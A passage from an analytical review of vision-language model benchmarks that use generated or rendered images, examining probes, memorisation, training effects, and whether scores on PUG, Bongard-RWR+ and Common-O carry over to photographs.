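*ActiveVision* and *BabyVision* both include line tracing. Gemini 3 Pro did well on the task in *BabyVision*, but Gemini 3.1 Pro traced no line correctly in *ActiveVision*, where the lines may be longer or more tangled. A graded series like those in *BYO-Eval*, with one more crossing at each level, would show where each model starts to fail.

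### Finding the cause of a failure

When a VLM miscounts circles, the image encoder may have lost the detail needed to count them, or the language component may not have used it. The VLM may also have misinterpreted the question, or the system may have shrunk the image before encoding it.

Researchers can test whether a model misunderstood a question by keeping the wording and making the picture easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the circled letter 95% of the time when the letters were three spaces apart, and both Claude models counted circles with at least 96% accuracy when the circles didn't overlap, so the models understood the questions. Hemmat and colleagues took a similar precaution with IllusionBench by using only shapes that the model could name in a plain picture. Another test is to reword the question, which changed Ghosh and colleagues' results very little.

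One test for shrinking is to vary the size of the image without changing its content. Doubling the size of the Percept-V images raised GPT-5-mini's average score across skills only from 54.8% to 55.6%, while halving it lowered the score to 41.2%. BlindTest accuracy was also similar at three image sizes for most tasks and models. These results make low resolution an unlikely cause but don't rule it out, because a system may shrink a larger image back to its usual input size. A better test is to crop the image to the relevant part and enlarge that part, so that the detail fills more of the available pixels.

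Extra space or pixels could help both the encoder and the language part, so neither of these tests can separate the two. A linear probe can, because it tests the encoder's output directly. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes for the two-circle and line-crossing tasks on the encoders of two small open-weight VLMs, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate. The complete models were right only 73% and 84% of the time on the circles, and 33% and 38% on the lines, where guessing gives 33%. The encoders had therefore preserved the detail needed for both tasks and passed it to the language part.

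The probes' success contradicts another explanation in the same paper, that the models fail because the encoder processes the image before the model considers the question. If this order of processing had lost the necessary detail, the probes would have failed too. But the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples of these tasks, and the VLMs were not. The comparison shows that the information was available, but a language model may still need similar training to use it. The comparison also covers only two tasks and two small models. Activation patching could test whether the language model uses the information.

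The LLaVA-OneVision models with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters have the same type of encoder but different language models. The larger one was much better at naming the circled letter, so the language model must have limited the smaller one, unless training also changed the encoder.

Retraining one part of a model at a time is less informative. Qwen2.5-VL scored 18.1% on Percept-V before Ghosh and colleagues trained it on images from the same generator. Training only the language part raised its score to 82.6%, and training only the encoder raised it to 75.8%. Each part could apparently learn to compensate for the other, so these gains don't show which one caused the original failures.

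### New images from a known generator

A model can't have memorised the answer to an image generated after its training, but a low score on new images doesn't prove that earlier scores came from memorised answers. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.3% on 600 automatically generated images and 60.3% to 90.0% on five older sets. Memorisation may explain part of this difference, but three of the older sets contain only yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess, and the new set was meant to expose weaknesses.

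Even when the test images are new, developers can train a model on unlimited images with the same shapes, layouts and questions once the generator's code is public. When Ghosh and colleagues trained all parts of Qwen2.5-VL on 60,000 such images, its score on the separate Percept-V test images rose from 18.1% to 84.3%. Its scores on two other sets that test similar basic abilities changed little, from 73.9% to 77.6% on one and from 46.3% to 46.0% on the other. The model had learned Percept-V's tasks without becoming much better at perception in general.

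A high score from a model whose training data are secret could have the same explanation, even if every test image is new. Testers can make this less likely by changing the generator as well as the random seed, for example by using shapes, layouts and drawing styles that the published code can't produce.

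## Do results on generated images carry over to photographs?

Changing the generator tests whether a score holds for other generated images, but most people who use a vision model want to know about photographs. They might ask whether the model that does best on generated images also does best on photographs, whether a model fails on both for the same reason, or whether training on generated images improves its answers about photographs. The answers can differ. For example, a set of rendered images might rank ten models in the same order as photographs would, even if many of the models' errors came from an odd rendering of glass that wouldn't appear in a photograph.

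*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that classifiers that were robust to artificial corruptions of photographs often did no better on natural shifts, such as a newly collected set of photographs. This result doesn't apply directly to generated scenes, because an artificial corruption adds noise or blur to an existing photograph without changing the scene, while a generator changes the scene and redraws it. But it shows that robustness in one kind of test may not extend to another.

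### Photorealistic rendering

One way to narrow the gap is to make generated images look more like photographs, so the *PUG* team used a game engine. Besides PUG: Animals, the team made three image sets. PUG: ImageNet tests classifiers on rendered objects from 151 ImageNet categories. PUG: SPAR tests whether a model can match pictures of animals with captions about their kind, position and texture. PUG: AR4T contains images for training models in similar skills.

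PUG: ImageNet has 122 images of each of 724 objects, or 88,328 in total. The 122 images cover 64 backgrounds, 18 camera angles, 18 rotations of the object, 9 textures, 7 lights and 6 sizes. (The main text lists seven sizes, but only six fit the total.) Each image changes one factor and leaves the others at their default values, because rendering every combination would have taken more than a billion images per object. As a result, the dataset can't be used to detect combined effects, such as an unusual angle that causes errors only on a busy background.

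The table shows the accuracy (%) of some of the classifiers on ImageNet photographs and on the rendered images for four of the factors. Swin is a vision transformer that processes images in local windows.

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Background | Size | Texture | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer | 85.8 | 34.6 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 30.9 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 |
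| Base vision transformer | 84.3 | 26.6 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 29.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 |
| CLIP, large | 72.8 | 33.0 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 |
| CLIP, base | 62.9 | 24.4 | 40.1 | 34.4 | 5.7 |

A model's rank on photographs is a poor predictor of its rank on rendered images. Swin beat the base vision transformer by 15 points or more on the background, size and lighting tests, although it was slightly worse on photographs. The large CLIP model was 13 points behind the large vision transformer on photographs but ahead of it on the size test.

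*PUG* found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor. The correlations ranged from −0.10 for texture to 0.61 for camera roll (tilting the camera sideways). The published p-values fit a sample of nine models, for which a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The paper's fuller table gives ImageNet and factor accuracy for twelve models. Across those twelve, the correlation for camera roll is 0.60, which would be significant at the same level. Camera roll is only one of ten factors, so this could be chance, but *PUG*'s result is better read as a lack of evidence than as evidence that ImageNet accuracy and factor accuracy are unrelated.

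Even with a larger sample, the disagreement would have two possible interpretations. The rendered images may expose weaknesses that an ordinary ImageNet score does not show, as the team believes, or some models may simply handle rendered surfaces better than others. Deciding between these would require photographs in which the same factors vary.

The names of the factors can be misleading. For light, six of the seven settings are strong colours such as pure red or green, which are rare in photographs. The team also set the images for this factor in an opera house, but varied the angle, size and texture of objects on plain salt flats. Accuracy between 3% and 19% under the coloured lights doesn't mean that classifiers would fail in an ordinary dim room.

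### Ranking models on both kinds of image

A direct comparison needs the same task on generated and real images. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) makes one using Bongard problems, visual puzzles that Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find the rule that separates them. In one problem, the arrows on the left point in different directions and those on the right all point the same way.

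Bongard's pictures were black-and-white drawings. An earlier dataset expressed the same rules in 60 problems made from real images, such as actual objects arranged like the arrows. To enlarge it, Pawlonka and colleagues had a VLM describe these images, produced variations on the descriptions and passed them to Flux.1-dev, an image-generating model. Two people checked each generated image, and the team rejected 30.2%. The final set has 5,400 problems based on 54 of the original 60, because the image model couldn't produce enough suitable pictures for the other six.

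The researchers then gave four VLMs problems with two or three images per side, in both real and generated versions. The models had to choose the rule from 2, 4, 8 or 16 candidates. Accuracy on the two versions correlated at above 0.99, which the researchers take as a sign that progress on the generated set will carry over reliably to real images.

This correlation is much weaker evidence than it appears. It summarises eight calculations, one for each combination of model and number of images per side. Each calculation has only four points, one for each number of candidate rules. Adding candidates makes the task harder whatever the images, because the score from guessing falls from 50% to 6.25%. The two sets of scores would therefore fall together even if they had little else in common.

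Suppose an invented model finds the rule in 80% of the generated problems but only 30% of the real ones, and guesses the rest. If it finds a share k of the rules and there are K candidates, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/K

| Candidate rules | Generated images, accuracy (%) | Real images, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 85.0 | 47.5 |
| 8 | 82.5 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 81.3 | 34.4 |

Both columns are linear functions of 1/K, so the correlation between them is exactly 1. Yet the gap between them grows from 25 to 47 percentage points, and the model is useless for most of the real problems. As with the chess-piece counts in *BYO-Eval*, a perfect correlation doesn't mean that the scores match.

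The average gaps that Pawlonka and colleagues report are more informative. They range from 1.25 to 7.0 percentage points, so the two versions were similar in difficulty for these models. But the gap was largest for the strongest model, which affects the ranking. The scores below are for three images per side and 16 candidates. The scores on generated images are published, while those on real images are estimates from the paper's regression lines, which predict a model's accuracy on real images from its accuracy on generated ones.

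| Model | Generated images (%) | Real images, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 54 | 39 |
| Qwen2-VL | 41 | 38 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19 | 22 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17 | 18 |

The models rank in the same order on real images, but InternVL's lead over Qwen shrinks from 13 points to about one. The line for InternVL has a typical error of about two points, so either model might be ahead on real images. Someone who chose InternVL for its results on generated images would get little or no advantage on real ones. Four models are also too few to show how well a generated test ranks models in general, especially when two are far ahead of the other two on both kinds of image.

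### Which kind of image is harder

Pawlonka and colleagues found the generated images slightly easier than the real ones on average. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) found the generated images harder. Their dataset, Common-O, contains about 10,600 pairs of images, and the model has to list the objects that appear in both. An answer counts as correct only if the list is exactly right. For 45% of the pairs, the researchers placed three to seven household objects on a simple background and photographed them with a phone. They rendered the rest in the Unreal engine, using 3D models.

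The best models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, each got 35% of the pairs right, and models were generally more accurate on the photographs than on the generated images. The gap was small for the weakest models, but they got too few pairs right for it to be large. For example, a version of PerceptionLM with 3 billion parameters scored 1.04% overall, so its accuracy on photographs would have been only 2.3% even if all its correct answers had been about photographs.

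The two studies used different kinds of generated image, which may explain why they disagree. Pawlonka and colleagues used an image model to generate pictures illustrating a particular rule and discarded those that failed to show it, which probably left clearer examples than photographs chosen to fit the rule. In a separate experiment, they built problems with two images per side and replaced one of the two with a rejected image. Average accuracy fell by 3.9 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so discarding the failed pictures had made the puzzles easier to solve.

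Ross and colleagues placed their rendered objects at random and limited them all to the same maximum size, so a rubber duck could be as large as a remote control. They also used floors of green marble and aluminium. They suggest that the unusual sizes and backgrounds made the rendered images harder, or that the images differed too much from the models' training data. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the rendered scenes were not copies of the photographed ones. Photographs with the same unusual sizes and backgrounds might be just as hard for the models.

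Common-O Complex is a harder set, with 8 to 16 objects per scene. The models tested on it got about 1% or less right. All its images are rendered, so these results don't show how much better the models would do on equally crowded photographs.

### Whether the errors have the same cause

Two tests can be equally hard on average but for different reasons. To check for this, Pawlonka and colleagues compared accuracy on real and generated images for each of their 54 rules, using problems with three images per side. For 40 rules, accuracy differed by no more than 10 percentage points. For seven it differed by 10 to 20 points, and for another seven by more than 20, always in favour of the generated images. The overall averages therefore don't show that some rules are much easier to recognise in generated images.

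Comparing results scene by scene would be a stricter test. Suppose a researcher renders 100 scenes and also builds and photographs each one, and a model gets 30 wrong in each version. If the errors are unrelated, the model will fail both versions of about nine scenes by chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). If the same property of the scene causes the errors in both versions, the number could be close to 30. Accuracy is 70% in both cases, so only the overlap distinguishes them. Arnould and colleagues' 80 recreated chess scenes suit this comparison, but a correlation between average counts can't show whether a model miscounted the same scenes in both versions.

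Even a large overlap has more than one possible explanation, because some scenes are hard for several reasons. Examining the model's internal processes can help explain the overlap. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL used different internal processes to locate an object in a drawing and in a photograph, so similar answers don't guarantee a similar process.

*PUG* tried to separate the effect of rendering from the effect of the factors without testing on photographs. It measured the accuracy of a ResNet-101, trained only on ImageNet photographs, on each of the 151 categories. The network recognised at least one image in every category except submarines, shirts and loupes. *PUG* reasoned that if a network recognises the objects in a category at least once, its other failures with them are probably due to the changed factors rather than to the rendering.

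One correct answer is weak evidence that the network can recognise an object. Its accuracy on locomotives was 0.31%, which fits one correct answer in 320 images. The published percentages all fit multiples of 64 images, so the check probably used just the 64 backgrounds for each object. A program that picked one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random would get at least one of 320 images right about 27% of the time. Fifteen categories had accuracies below 5%, which poor 3D models could explain as well as difficult backgrounds. The team acknowledges that the quality of the objects varies considerably. The argument is much stronger for soccer balls, which the network always recognised, and pineapples, which it recognised 95.6% of the time.

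A similar difficulty affects a result from PUG: SPAR. The best model named a single animal correctly in 94% of images on the salt flats, but in only 78% across all ten backgrounds. The team attributes this drop to the backgrounds. But the captions in the larger test also named the background, so the model had to choose among 320 captions instead of 32. The salt flats were also the models' best background. Some of the drop would probably have occurred even if background had no effect on how well the model recognised animals.

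### Training on generated images

A model that improves on photographs after training on generated images must have learned something that applies to both. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* with a simple spatial task, identifying where an object is in an image. They generated images in which every position was equally common and every label was correct, then fine-tuned several VLMs on them. As few as 130 samples evened out the models' performance across the image and reduced common biases.

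Fine-tuning on generated images also improved performance by 13% on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. (This could mean that accuracy rose from, say, 60% to 73%, or only to about 68%.) The models fine-tuned on generated images did better than models trained on COCO's full training set. Rizzoli and colleagues argue that collections of real scenes tend to contain labelling errors and uneven distributions. For example, if most photographed objects are near the centre, a model can do well by predicting "centre" too often, and more photographs of the same kind won't correct this bias.

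The small number of samples suggests that the models already had much of the information about positions and learned to use it in their answers, rather than learning to detect positions from scratch. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' probes suggested something similar, since the encoders of two small VLMs had preserved details that the complete models failed to report.

A model can also improve on photographs for reasons other than better vision. The *PUG* team fine-tuned a CLIP model on the 249,986 training images of PUG: AR4T. Each image has a caption such as "Banana to the left of chair inside museum", and many images have a counterpart with the relation reversed. The team shifted every object by a small random distance so that the model couldn't identify the relation from exact coordinates. They then tested the model on PUG: SPAR and on ARO, a benchmark that pairs each photograph with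 one correct caption and at least one altered version of that caption.

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations between objects | 59.2 | 68.4 |
| ARO, properties of objects | 62.2 | 65.5 |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 48.0 | 57.8 |
| ARO, word order in Flickr30k captions | 60.0 | 69.7 |
| PUG: SPAR, left or right, one animal | 49.8 | 50.8 |
| PUG: SPAR, left or right, two animals | 54.4 | 54.2 |

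The average score on ARO rose by 8 percentage points. But on PUG: SPAR, where the model chose between two captions, its accuracy at distinguishing left from right stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. With one animal, it gave six more correct answers out of 640. Training on a million images instead of 250,000 raised the ARO average by another two points and left the SPAR scores unchanged.

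The contrast makes sense if the model became better at judging captions rather than pictures. In ARO, a model might have to choose whether a photograph shows "the horse eating the grass" or "the grass eating the horse". An earlier study that the team cites found that a model can solve most of the benchmark without the images, so the team treats its own gain as a sign that ARO is unreliable. A researcher who had tested only on ARO might have reported that rendered images taught CLIP about spatial relations in photographs.

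Researchers could help separate these possibilities by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same images with the answers shuffled among them. The wording and the balance of answers would stay the same, but the labels would carry no information about the images. Any improvement by this copy on photographs would have to come from the wording or the balance, so only the first copy's additional gain would be evidence of better vision.

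A test made of generated images is useful if scores on it predict how various models, none of them trained on its images, will do on photographs. A training experiment compares a model with an earlier version of itself, so even a real improvement in vision doesn't show whether the test would put ten other models in the right order. A test can also be useful when training on it doesn't improve vision. Practising on an optician's chart doesn't improve eyesight, but the chart still predicts fairly well who can read a road sign.

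High scores after training may also be specific to the generator, as Qwen2.5-VL's gains on Percept-V largely were.

### Supporting a claim about real-world robustness

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a rendered test measures how well classifiers cope with unusual backgrounds in photographs. The most direct evidence would come from scenes that exist in both forms:

1. Choose some objects that have accurate 3D models, photograph each one on a usual and an unusual background, and render the same scenes with the same camera position and lighting.
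2. Test a varied group of models that have not trained on images from the generator.
3. For each model, calculate how far its accuracy falls when the background changes, separately for the photographs and the rendered images.
4. Compare the falls in size as well as in order, and check whether the models fail on the same scenes.

The third step matters because accuracy and robustness are different. If unusual backgrounds reduce a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60% on photographs and from 70% to 40% on rendered scenes, the rendered test underestimates accuracy by 20 points but measures the effect of the background correctly. If accuracy on the rendered scenes falls only to 65%, the test misses most of that effect, even though 65% is closer than 40% to the 60% accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds.

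If the true correlation between the two falls were 0.6, a study would also need about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. With nine models, the study would miss it more often than not. The models should differ in design and training data, since rendered surfaces would probably affect 20 versions of one network in the same way.

Building real scenes is slow, but researchers can build and photograph a random sample of the generated scenes and rely on generated images for the rest, provided that they report the uncertainty from sampling. Their conclusion then covers only the kinds of object and change in the sample. If results on photographs and generated images agree for household objects on different tables, that is little evidence that they would agree for pedestrians in fog.
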